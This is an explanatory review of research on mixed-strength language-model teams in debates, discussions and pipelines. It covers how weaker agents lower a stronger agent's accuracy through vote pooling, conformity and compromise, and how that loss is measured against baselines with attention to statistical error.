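# When a weaker language model drags down a stronger one: failures in debates and pipelines, and attempts to fix them

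## What counts as a weaker model degrading a stronger one?

A large language model is a program that generates text. In a multi-agent system, several of these models, called agents, work on one task and read what the others wrote. A uniform team runs on copies of one model, while a mixed team runs on different models, one of which is usually better at the task than the rest. The stronger of two models is the one that scores higher when it works alone on the task, so the same model can be strong in one team and weak in another. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a strong model, but GPT-4o came last of the four models that *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) put together for a set of hard science questions.

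A team of a strong and a weak model sometimes does worse than the strong model would have done alone. Researchers have tried to prevent this by tailoring the strong model's messages to what the weak one can use (adapted guidance), letting the strong model write the opening turns (relay inference), changing the instructions or the training, and withholding some messages before another model reads them (filtering). Many of the experiments used models that were small or old by late 2026, so applying their results to newer models is an extrapolation.

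### Debate, discussion and pipeline

In multi-agent debate, each model first answers a question on its own and gives its reasons. In every later round, each model sees the question, its own last answer, and the other models' answers and reasons, then writes a new answer. The models are not assigned sides to defend. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two of these later rounds with teams of three models and took the majority of the final answers as the team's answer. In many of their mixed teams, that answer was less accurate than a vote without the debate.

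Open team discussion is less structured. Pappu and El's teams had four agents and no assigned roles. Each agent gave a private opinion, then stated it to the group. The team then talked for four rounds in random speaking order, and every agent could see the whole transcript. At the end, each agent answered separately and the majority answer became the team's answer, with ties broken at random.

A pipeline is a fixed sequence of stages, with no vote, in which an upstream model sends a message and a downstream model works on what it receives. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the shortest version. An upstream model drafts an answer, and a downstream model reads the draft alongside its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or the layout of a database, and writes the final answer.

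The obvious reason to pair unequal models is cost, since a cheap model can take the routine turns and leave the rest to an expensive one. Another reason is that the stronger model may lack access to something the task needs. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Collaboration Gap* that privacy rules and organisational boundaries leave agents with different information, tools and permissions, so the agent that holds the needed file may not be the one that reasons best. Unequal models can also be paired without anyone choosing it. When two companies' agents have to deal with each other, neither company controls which model the other runs, and the other may well pick a weak one to save money.

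Some results also supported the idea. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that three debating copies of ChatGPT got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, against 67.0% for one copy and 69.0% for a majority vote. ChatGPT and Google's Bard together solved 17 of 20 school maths problems, while ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard alone solved 11. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that models tend to write better responses when given other models' outputs, even outputs worse than their own. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) later questioned whether mixing different models was beneficial.

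### Degraded compared with what?

The same result can look like a success or a failure depending on what it is compared with. Pappu and El tested a team of four models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini got 73.5% correct, Claude 3.5 Haiku 59.5%, Claude 3 Haiku 37.5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 33.5%. After a discussion in which the models were not told which of them was best, the team scored 63% on 100 problems.

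| Baseline | Score | The team's 63% by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 51.0% | 12 points higher |
| Vote before discussion | 61.0% | 2 points higher |
| Solo baseline (GPT-4o-mini alone) | 73.5% | 10.5 points lower |
| At-least-one-correct score | 79.0% | 16 points lower |

Whether a weaker model degrades a stronger one should be judged against the solo baseline, which is the strong model's accuracy when it works alone on the same questions. Anyone who can run the team could run the strong model by itself for less money, so a team that only matches this baseline isn't worth the extra cost. Gong and colleagues recall a result from decision theory that an extra signal cannot hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. A strong model that could disregard bad messages would therefore never do worse, on average, for having read them. If the team falls short of the solo baseline,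 something in the arrangement took away an option the strong model had. The shortfall alone doesn't show how this happened. The strong model may have been outvoted, or it may have changed its answer.

A fair baseline also gives the lone model the same information as the team. In Davidson and Fourney's maze task, two agents each see a map with about half the cells hidden and have to agree on every move. For the solo comparison, one model gets both partial maps. Otherwise, the difficulty of combining two maps would look like harm caused by collaboration.

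Beating the average member is a much lower bar than matching the best one. Pappu and colleagues call the first weak synergy and the second strong synergy. A team with weak synergy does better than a randomly picked member would on average, but it can still score far below its strongest model, as the MATH-500 team does.

The at-least-one-correct score, by contrast, is too high a baseline for judging degradation. It counts every question that at least one member answered correctly, so it is the most a team could score by choosing among its members' answers. Falling short of it is no evidence of degradation, because the strong model alone also falls short whenever another member correctly answers a question it gets wrong. Pappu and El's largest reported benchmark gap, 41.1% on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, is the team's shortfall as a percentage of this upper limit. The team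 scored 28% against a limit of 47.5%, while its best member alone scored 29%.

The last comparison is with a weak–weak pair, which follows the same procedure but replaces the strong model with a second weak one. If a strong–weak pair scores lower than this, as it did on average in the guidance experiments of Wang and colleagues, the strong partner's contribution was less useful to the pair than a weak partner's. That is surprising, but it doesn't show that the strong model got worse. In their main maths and programming tests, the weak model wrote the final solution, and the comparison doesn't include the strong model's accuracy when working alone.

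### Loss from pooling and loss from talking

The vote before discussion is the majority answer of the group before its members have read each other. It makes it possible to split the total loss in two:

solo baseline − result after discussion = (solo baseline − vote before discussion) + (vote before discussion − result after discussion)

The first bracket is the loss from pooling, and the second is the loss from talking. A negative value in either is a gain. For the MATH-500 team, pooling lost 12.5 points and talking recovered 2, for a total loss of 10.5. Someone who saw only the total might wrongly blame the conversation.

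An invented example shows how large the pooling part can get. Suppose a strong model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, two weak models answer 50% correctly, and all three make their mistakes independently. When the strong model is right, the vote is right unless both weak models are wrong, so it is right 75% of the time. When the strong model is wrong, both weak models have to be right, which happens 25% of the time. The accuracy of the majority vote is

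0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

and 20 points are gone before anyone speaks. If a debate then brought the team to 64%, talking would have cost another 6. If it brought the team to 85%, talking would have gained 15, and the team would still be 5 points behind the strong model alone.

The loss in this example comes from giving three unequal models equal votes, and it would occur even if none of them were gullible or agreeable. A rule that always took the strong model's answer would avoid it, provided someone knows which model is strong. Weak partners don't always cause a loss. By the same arithmetic, two weak models that were each right 75% of the time would leave the vote's accuracy at exactly 90%, and better ones would raise it. The example also shows why the at-least-one-correct score needs care. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right half the time does no better than random guessing,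 yet adding two such models raises that score from 90% to 97.5% without adding any knowledge.

Voting tends to help when every model on the team is the same. Three copies of the 90% model would reach 97.2% if their errors were independent, but real copies share many of their mistakes and gain less. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on seven benchmarks. One copy averaged 72.1%, and a vote without discussion averaged 76.9%. After two rounds of debate in which every copy read all the others' responses, the vote averaged 73.8%. Debate therefore erased about 3 of the almost 5 points gained by voting, even though the team had no weaker model. When a mixed team loses accuracy after debate, some of the loss may come from debate itself rather than from the weaker model.

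Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why debate adds so little. In their model, each agent keeps a tally of support for every possible answer and chooses its answer at random, weighted by the tally. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds one count for each answer it saw. If an agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief among the agents it reads, its expected belief is unchanged after the round (a process called a martingale). Some debates drift towards the truth and others away from it, but the drifts cancel out on average. The equal-belief condition fits copies of one model at the start of a debate, but not a strong model among weak ones. In that case, the strong model's expected belief in the correct answer falls towards the group's average while the weak models' beliefs rise. This account is idealised, because every agent counts all answers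 alike and ignores the quality of the reasons, but it shows that reading other agents' answers can make a strong model less accurate even when its way of weighing them seems reasonable.

Researchers track individual answers to see how models affect each other during a discussion. A harmful flip occurs when a model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading another model's message. The flip is called an answer substitution if the model adopts the specific wrong answer in the message rather than making a different error. The change in a model's accuracy is the number of flips from wrong to right minus the number of harmful flips, divided by the number of questions. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when a model makes many harmful flips.

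Models in a pipeline don't vote, so the upstream model can affect the downstream one only through its message. Gong and colleagues measure this effect by having the downstream model answer the same items with and without the upstream message. The value of the message is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it, so a negative value means the message lowered accuracy. The score without the message serves as the downstream model's solo baseline, but one still has to check that the downstream model is the stronger of the two.

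### How much of a difference is chance

Many of the experiments used few questions, and a score on a small sample is a rough estimate of what the model would score on all questions of that kind. The usual measure of the roughness is the standard error. For an accuracy *s* on *n* questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

With 50 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from 36% to 64%. The standard error falls to 5 points with 100 questions and to 2 points with 625. Wang and Zhu's guidance experiments used 50 maths problems, 50 programming problems and 20 routing problems.

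Comparisons are noisier than single scores because both scores contain error. If two systems each score near 50% on separate sets of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. Giving both systems the same questions helps because they tend to miss the same ones, which cancels part of the error. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of about 7 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the standard methods usually make error bars too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions, so these figures are better treated as minimums.

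The team was tested on 100 MATH-500 problems, so its 2-point gain from discussion amounts to two problems and could easily be chance. Its 10.5-point shortfall against GPT-4o-mini is about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent samples, and a little over 2 if we assume a correlation of 0.5. A real loss on this benchmark is therefore likely, but a single comparison of this size is not conclusive.

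## Does debating with a weaker model lower accuracy?

Wynn and colleagues tested whether debating with a weaker model lowers accuracy, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B (GPT, Llama and Mistral from here on). All three are small and far behind the models of late 2026. The researchers formed all ten possible teams of three, including teams made up of three copies of one model, and compared each team's vote before and after a debate.

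The questions came from three benchmarks: CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge, with five answer options), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects, with four options) and GSM8K (school maths problems with numerical answers). When each model answered alone, GPT scored 74.8% on CommonSenseQA, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K. Llama scored 57.0%, 55.6% and 76.4%, and Mistral scored 41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%. Each score is an average over five random seeds, with 100 randomly drawn questions per benchmark.

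### Accuracy before and after debate

After answering alone, the models revised their answers twice. Each time, the prompt told them to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", examine all the solutions and give an updated answer. It contained no hint about which model wrote a response or how reliable that model was. These are some of the results on MMLU, with standard errors:

| Team | Vote before discussion | After debate | Change | Best member alone |
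|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT, two Mistrals | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 58.8 ± 1.2 | −7.0 | 82.6 |
| Two GPTs, one Mistral | 82.8 ± 2.7 | 80.8 ± 2.8 | −2.0 | 82.6 |
| One GPT, one Llama, one Mistral | 57.8 ± 3.1 | 63.4 ± 2.1 | +5.6 | 82.6 |
| Two Llamas, one Mistral | 51.8 ± 2.2 | 43.6 ± 1.9 | −8.2 | 55.6 |
| Three Llamas | 61.6 ± 2.4 | 57.8 ± 1.8 | −3.8 | 55.6 |
| Three Mistrals | 33.6 ± 1.8 | 24.4 ± 2.9 | −9.2 | 34.0 |

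The team of one GPT and two Mistrals ended 23.8 points below GPT alone. Pooling votes accounts for 16.8 of those points (82.6 − 65.8) and debating for 7.0 (65.8 − 58.8), so most of the loss came from giving the Mistrals two of the three votes. Debating raised the score of the team of three different models by 5.6 points, but the team still finished 19.2 points below GPT alone because pooling had already lowered its score by 24.8.

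Even the 7 points lost during the debate could have been lost without GPT changing its answer, as a result on GSM8K suggests. A team of one GPT and two Mistrals has a correct majority only if at least one Mistral is right, which can happen on at most about 68% of the questions (twice Mistral's accuracy of 34.2%). Yet the vote before the debate scored 90.2%, so GPT's answer must often have won when all three models disagreed. If the two Mistrals then settled on the same wrong answer during the debate, they would outvote GPT even if it kept its original answer.

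### How much of the loss comes from the weaker partner?

Wynn and colleagues conclude that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. The evidence is weak for groups of two GPTs and one Llama or Mistral. These groups lost accuracy in five of six comparisons, but the largest drop was 2.2 points, and every drop was smaller than its standard error if we treat the scores before and after debate as independent samples. A paired analysis would be more sensitive because both scores come from the same questions, but the published standard errors describe each score separately and so don't allow one.

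The claim is better supported for the team of two Llamas and a Mistral, whose accuracy fell by 8.0 points on CommonSenseQA, 8.2 on MMLU and 6.8 on GSM8K. The MMLU and GSM8K drops are more than twice their standard errors. Of the 21 results for mixed teams, 15 were drops and six were gains, but only four of the drops and two of the gains were more than twice their standard errors.

Teams made up of copies of one model also lost accuracy. Three copies of Mistral fell 9.2 points on MMLU, to about the level of random guessing among four options. Across all three benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 points for uniform teams and 2.0 for mixed ones, so mixing models did not make debate more harmful on average. The comparison is balanced because each model makes up a third of the debaters in both sets of teams.

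A better experiment would use the same questions and the same first answers from GPT in every condition, and vary only what GPT reads before it answers again: nothing, responses from two other GPTs, or responses from two Mistrals. It would score GPT's own final answers rather than the vote. The difference in accuracy between reading GPT responses and reading Mistral responses would be the effect of weaker partners, and the difference between reading nothing and reading GPT responses would be the effect of debate itself.

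The published results allow a rough version of this comparison, in which a Mistral replaces one member of a uniform team. Teams of three Llamas lost 4.4, 3.8 and 3.4 points on the three benchmarks, so about half of the loss for two Llamas and a Mistral would probably have occurred without the Mistral. Replacing one Llama with a Mistral added 3.6, 4.4 and 3.4 points of loss. The same swap in a team of three GPTs added 1.4, 2.8 and 0.8. None of these six differences is large compared with its error, but all are in the same direction. This is suggestive evidence that a weaker partner makes debate worse, though the effect looks much smaller than the loss from pooling.

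Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a much larger comparison with 80 mixed teams drawn from 19 open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters). They sorted the models into strong, middling and weak by accuracy alone. Each team of three debated for three rounds, producing nine responses per question. As a control, the same three models each gave three independent responses, and a majority vote decided the answer. Every team answered 100 questions on each of four benchmarks.

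Debate averaged 88.4% and the control 89.4%. The difference of 1.04 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 1.61, and a second set of questions gave 0.93. The results by team make-up separate the effect of having weak members from the effect of debating with them:

| Team | Debate | Vote of nine independent responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7 | 93.2 | +0.4 |
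| Two strong, one weak | 91.7 | 92.2 | −0.6 |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4 | 89.3 | −1.9 |
| Three weak | 75.6 | 76.7 | −1.1 |

Replacing two of three strong models with weak ones lowered accuracy by 3.9 points under voting and 6.3 points under debate. More than half of the decline under debate therefore appears without any discussion, as in Wynn and colleagues' experiment. The additional loss from debating is uncertain because each row covers only eight teams, and the confidence intervals for the rows with both strong and weak models include zero. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* also compares debate with a vote over nine independent answers, rather than over the three that a team has before discussion.

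The control also does not show whether a mixed team beats copies of its best member. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for debate methods, mixed teams only occasionally did better than the best single-model team, so anyone who knows which model is strongest would usually do at least as well with copies of it.

### Experiments in which debate helped

In the ten teams that Ferreira and colleagues measured round by round, the first exchange of answers raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%, and further rounds added almost nothing. Counting each model's work on each question as one case, debate changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams. Debate was less accurate than the control because six more independent answers improved accuracy slightly more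 than six revised ones.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* may disagree with Wynn and colleagues partly because most of its models are newer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two papers also got opposite results with similar versions of Mistral-7B. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, one copy scored 40% on MMLU alone, and three copies scored 60% after debate. Wynn and colleagues used a slightly earlier version, and its score fell from 34.0% alone to 24.4% after three copies debated.

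Scoring errors are another possible cause. Ferreira and colleagues found that models in a debate routinely quote the others' answers before giving their own. A program that takes the first answer it finds in a response may record an answer the model was about to reject, so they used the last answer instead. They also found that long debates could exceed the amount of text a model can process. The model then returned an empty response, which counted as wrong. In their teams made up of copies of one model, this error alone made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, and the gap almost vanished once they fixed it. It is unknown whether either problem affected the scores in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, but a drop to guessing level is a good reason to check.

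Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found much larger gains on logic puzzles, using both mixed and uniform teams. In these puzzles, several characters make statements, and the solver must work out who always tells the truth, who always lies and who may do either. The models discussed one character at a time and could revise their answer for that character after each discussion. The share of puzzles that the team solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight.

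A stronger model, GPT-5, broke ties in the teams' final answers, which may account for some of the teams' gain. But the members' own answers also improved, from 35% to 77% on the four-character puzzles. The experiment lacks a condition in which the models work through the characters one by one without reading each other's arguments. A second careful pass probably helps on this kind of puzzle, and the debate gave every model both a second pass and its teammates' arguments.

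In the same experiment, when the majority was wrong, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer in 34.4% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, compared with only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Even the stronger models usually failed, which is a problem for any team in which weak models hold the majority. However, a model may also fail because the puzzle is too hard for it.

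### What the changed answers reveal

Wynn and colleagues also found that, in most of their teams, answers changed from right to wrong between rounds more often than from wrong to right. In one case, GPT had to compare the chance of rolling more than 3 on a die with the chance of rolling two even numbers in a row. It correctly calculated 50% and 25%, a difference of 25 points. After reading responses from a Llama model and a Mistral model, it put the chance of a second even number at one third, as if the first roll had used up one of the even faces, and changed its answer to 33.33 points.

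Wynn and colleagues infer that stronger models give up correct answers more often than weaker models learn correct ones from them. They suspect that training on human approval has made the models too agreeable. The count of changed answers is weak evidence for this. If more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the models' average accuracy falls by definition, so the count can't explain the fall.

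Strong models also have more correct answers to lose. Suppose GPT is right on 83 questions out of 100 and Mistral on 34, and both switch at random between right and wrong on one question in ten. A team of two GPTs and one Mistral would then make 20 harmful flips and 10 corrections per 100 questions, even though no model had been persuaded of anything.

Models were most likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when no other agent agreed with them, as one would expect if models conform to the group. This matters particularly for mixed teams, because a strong model with two weak partners will more often be alone when it is right than a strong model among its equals.

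But a model whose answer differs from all the others may also be less confident in it. In a team of copies, an answer that only one copy gave is probably one that copy would often not repeat if asked again. The answer could therefore change even if the model saw no other answers. To separate conformity from this instability, an experiment needs a condition in which the model reconsiders its answer without seeing the others' answers.

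### Conformity and random changes

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, added that condition. They gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to teams of five copies of GPT-4o, an older and larger relative of GPT-4o-mini. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the analysis used 1,040 of these, giving 5,200 first answers. Starting from the same first answer each time, each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing their answers and reasons.

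Models changed 37.0% of their answers when reconsidering alone, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasons. A study that attributed every change after a debate to the other agents would therefore have greatly overstated their effect here. The rate of change when reconsidering alone also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus 74.1%, each on the questions where its own copies disagreed. The wording of the prompt matters too. When GPT-4o was tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed 8.8% of its answers when told to "answer again" and 16.7% when told to "reconsider". Wynn and colleagues' request for "an updated answer" may encourage changes in the same way.

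Hao and colleagues define strict conformity as a copy keeping its answer when it reconsiders alone but adopting another copy's answer after seeing it. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases in which the copy kept its answer alone. Conformity is thus real and common, although some of these cases must be noise, because an answer that held in one control call might have changed in another. Of the 960 changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

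How often a copy gave up an answer depended heavily on how many of the other four shared it. The table includes only answers that held when the copy reconsidered alone, and counts a wrong answer only if at least one other copy had the right one:

| Others sharing the answer | Correct answer lost after seeing answers | Correct answer lost after seeing reasons too | Wrong answer corrected after seeing answers | Wrong answer corrected after seeing reasons too |
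|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| One | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| Two | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Three | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

A copy that was the only one with the right answer almost always abandoned it after reading the others' reasons, though there were only 98 such cases. When at least some others shared its answer, a copy was more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, so the copies were not simply following the majority. After adjusting for support, Hao and colleagues found that corrections were 8 to 9 points more likely than changes from right to wrong.

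These figures still reflect both the effect of the others' answers and the difficulty of the questions. To separate the two, Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that a copy had answered wrongly, kept its first answer the same, and changed only the four answers it saw from the others. When none of the four was correct, the copy answered 5.6% of the questions correctly. It answered 14.0% correctly when one was correct, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. These differences must come from the answers it saw, since nothing else changed.

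That dependence is useful when the models are equally capable, because the majority is usually more reliable than a lone dissenter. It should harm a strong model debating several weaker ones, since their majority is much less reliable. This is an inference, because Hao and colleagues did not test teams that mixed strong and weak models.

Reading the others' reasons had an effect beyond seeing their answers. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer while reconsidering alone and after seeing the others' answers, but adopted one of those answers when it also read the reasons. Of these changes, 146 corrected a wrong answer and 166 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A weak partner can also do damage without being in the majority if it writes a convincing argument. In a separate test on 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, a single partner gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted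 the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it came without reasons and 87.0% when it came with a plausible false argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20.0% and 37.2%.

In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, exchanging answers did not make the team more accurate than reconsidering alone. The majority vote scored 76.2% before any revision and 77.35% after the copies had reconsidered alone. It also scored 77.35% after they had read each other's answers and reasons, which took 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 team answers and made 107 others wrong.

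Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested much newer models in uniform and mixed teams. One team had three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, another had three different GPT-5.6 models, and a third combined Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The models debated 50 survey questions about political and social issues, in pairs or threes. These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't be used to count harmful flips or identify the weaker model, but it does show how readily the models changed their positions.

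Models rarely switched options in the two-member debates. They did so in 4.1% of turns in the team of copies, 5.2% in the GPT-5.6 team and 4.8% in the team from three developers. In 92% to 97% of cases, a model ended with the option it started with. When Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose its partner's conclusion, the partner changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

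To test whether the arguments had any effect besides changing answers, Qian had two of the models rate their own earlier statements from 1 to 7, once after reading a partner's argument and once after reading meaningless filler of about the same length. When each side leaned towards disagreeing with the other, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after an argument. Inkling's barely differed, at 6.97 and 6.84. Qwen's support for its own reasoning weakened, but it usually kept its answer.

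This stubbornness is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to give in to other agents. The newer models may explain it, but the questions were also different. They were about political opinions, which involve no calculation where a partner could point out a mistake. Each model could also see the answer it had already given, and this alone had a large effect. Qwen's probability of choosing its original option was 45.9% when it saw only the question and 93.0% when the text included its earlier answer.

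## Why do mixed teams fall short of their best member?

The debaters in Wynn and colleagues' experiments had no hint about which of the others to trust. Pappu and colleagues named the most knowledgeable member in the prompt for some of their discussion teams and, in the ranking tasks, told the other members to start from its answer. If teams fell short only because they couldn't tell who was right, these teams should have matched their expert.

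A team's shortfall can be divided into an identification gap and a leveraging gap. The identification gap is what the team loses by not knowing who the expert is, measured by comparing its results with and without being told. The leveraging gap is what the team still loses when it knows who the expert is but doesn't follow them, measured by comparing its result after being told with the expert's own.

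### Ranking tasks with one well-informed agent

Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In Moon survival, a crew that has crashed on the Moon ranks its salvaged equipment by importance. Lost at Sea is a similar task about people adrift on the ocean, and the third task is about choosing a student body president. A ranking's error is the total number of places its items are from their correct positions, so an item ranked third that belongs first adds 2. The standard Moon exercise has 15 items, so a random order would have an average error of about 75.

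In one version of each task, the researchers gave expert information to a single agent out of four. In another version, they split the information among several agents and used one agent with all of it as the solo baseline. The teams were four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four copies of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each, with ten runs per kind of team. These are the average errors in the first version of the paper (lower is better):

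| Task | Who had the information | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Informed agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | One agent | 25.1 | 25.4 | about 15 |
| Moon survival | Several agents | 30.1 | 29.4 | about 16 |
| Lost at Sea | One agent | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20 to 21 |
| Lost at Sea | Several agents | 30.9 | 29.5 | about 21 |
| Student body president | One agent | 6.1 | 4.6 | about 2.6 |
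| Student body president | Several agents | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

On the Moon task with one expert, the team's error was about 25 whether or not the prompt named the expert, while the expert's error alone was about 15. The identification gap was therefore close to zero, and the leveraging gap was about 10 places. Every member stated its ranking at the start of the discussion, so the team could have avoided the loss by copying the expert's ranking.

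The prompt identified the agent with the most accurate ranking and instructed everyone to adopt that ranking in full. Members could propose a change only if they identified a specific misplaced item and gave clear reasons for moving it. The prompt also told them to avoid "compromising or averaging". When several agents had information, it listed which agent had information about which items.

Naming the experts helped on the student body president task. It lowered the error from 6.1 to 4.6 with one expert, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors, and halved the gap when several agents had information. On the two survival tasks, the changes were smaller than their standard errors.

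The latest version of the paper also uses GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps those that score well. The resulting Moon prompt is much stricter. Agents must treat the expert's ranking as correct by default, reject any change that another agent can argue against equally well, and never move an item to a middle position. The published abstract still reports that teams fall short when they know who the expert is.

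The expert in these tasks had better information than its teammates but was not more capable. In two of the three kinds of team, all four members were copies of the same model. The results therefore show that agents can fail to use knowledge that one of them has, which is related to, but different from, a weak model holding back a strong one. A more capable model might defend its answer better than a copy that was only given better information.

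### Benchmarks with unequal models

The benchmark teams combined models of different ability. Each team answered 100 questions, in two runs, from one of five benchmarks: MATH-500, SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. The latest version of the paper reports gaps of 6.3% to 41.1%, while the first version reported 8.1% to 37.6%.

All of these gaps are measured against the at-least-one-correct score. The team with the largest reported gap, 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, scored only 1 point below its best member, which is well within chance on 100 questions. The MATH-500 team scored 10.5 points below its best member.

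For the other benchmarks, the first version of the paper says only that the best member typically scored 5% to 15% below the at-least-one-correct score. That would put the best member between the mid-70s and mid-80s on GPQA Diamond, where the team scored 74%, and between the high 70s and high 80s on MMLU-Pro, where the team scored 85%. The GPQA Diamond team therefore probably did worse than its best member, while the MMLU-Pro team may have matched its own.

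The first version also gives the teams' accuracy when the prompt named an expert. The last two columns follow from the others:

| Benchmark | Expert not named | Expert named | At-least-one-correct score | Identification gap | Leveraging gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 50% | 54% | 61.5% | 4 | 7.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74% | 82% | 88.5% | 8 | 6.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 35% | 46.5% | 6 | 11.5 |
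| MATH-500 | 67% | 73% | 79% | 6 | 6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85% | 89% | 92.5% | 4 | 3.5 |

Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams fail mainly because they don't follow the expert, not because they can't identify it. This is clearly true of the two survival tasks. On the benchmarks, the identification gap averages 5.6 points and the leveraging gap 7.0, so the two contribute almost equally. Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks when the expert was named, so naming it probably had some effect, even though the 8-point gain on GPQA Diamond is only about two standard errors.

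On the benchmarks, the researchers chose the named expert separately for each question, using the answer key to find a member that had answered correctly. They named the model with the best overall accuracy only when every member was wrong. One of the GEPA prompts even says that the expert's answer is known to be correct. A team that always followed this advice would have reached the at-least-one-correct score, but nobody using a team on new questions could give it such advice.

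On MATH-500, the team scored 73%, about the same as GPT-4o-mini alone (73.5%), even though the prompt pointed to a correct answer whenever a member had one. It would be useful to know how the teams do when the prompt names the same model on every question, since a user could realistically supply that information.

How the expert is described may also matter. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that a stated record of past accuracy shifted the answer preferences of three small open-weight models more than professional status did. For GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, GEPA kept a single sentence that called one agent "the relative expert on this topic" and gave no record of its accuracy. Information about members can change a discussion's result in some settings. In *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026), the majority's accuracy rose by 10.5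 points when six models were told how readily each of the others gave in to a user's false claim.

### Splitting the difference

Pappu and colleagues attribute the leveraging gap to compromise. An agent that learns who the expert is can adopt the expert's view, or it can treat that view as one more opinion to balance against its own, which pulls the result away from the better answer.

In one Moon discussion, a member wanted to move the portable heating unit up to 7th place. The expert refused, arguing that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and that their spacesuits already managed temperature. Another member called these points valid and proposed 8th place as a compromise.

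Similar behaviour has appeared in simpler experiments. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), each agent held a number and had to agree with the others on a common value. Agents that weren't told how to reach agreement mostly averaged the numbers.

To measure compromise, Pappu and El had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in about 30 conversations per ranking task, all with a named expert. Two people checked a sample of 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of its labels. The table shows how the number of turns of each kind correlated with the size of the team's shortfall. A positive number means that teams with more of the behaviour lost more:

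| Behaviour | Moon survival | Lost at Sea | Student body president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert compromises | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

The correlations fit the compromise explanation on two tasks. On Lost at Sea, none of them differs reliably from zero, and the one for experts who held their position has the opposite sign. Yet with a named expert, teams lost about 10.6 places on both Lost at Sea and the Moon task. This weakens the case for compromise but doesn't rule it out, because a correlation of 0.18 in 30 conversations is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.5.

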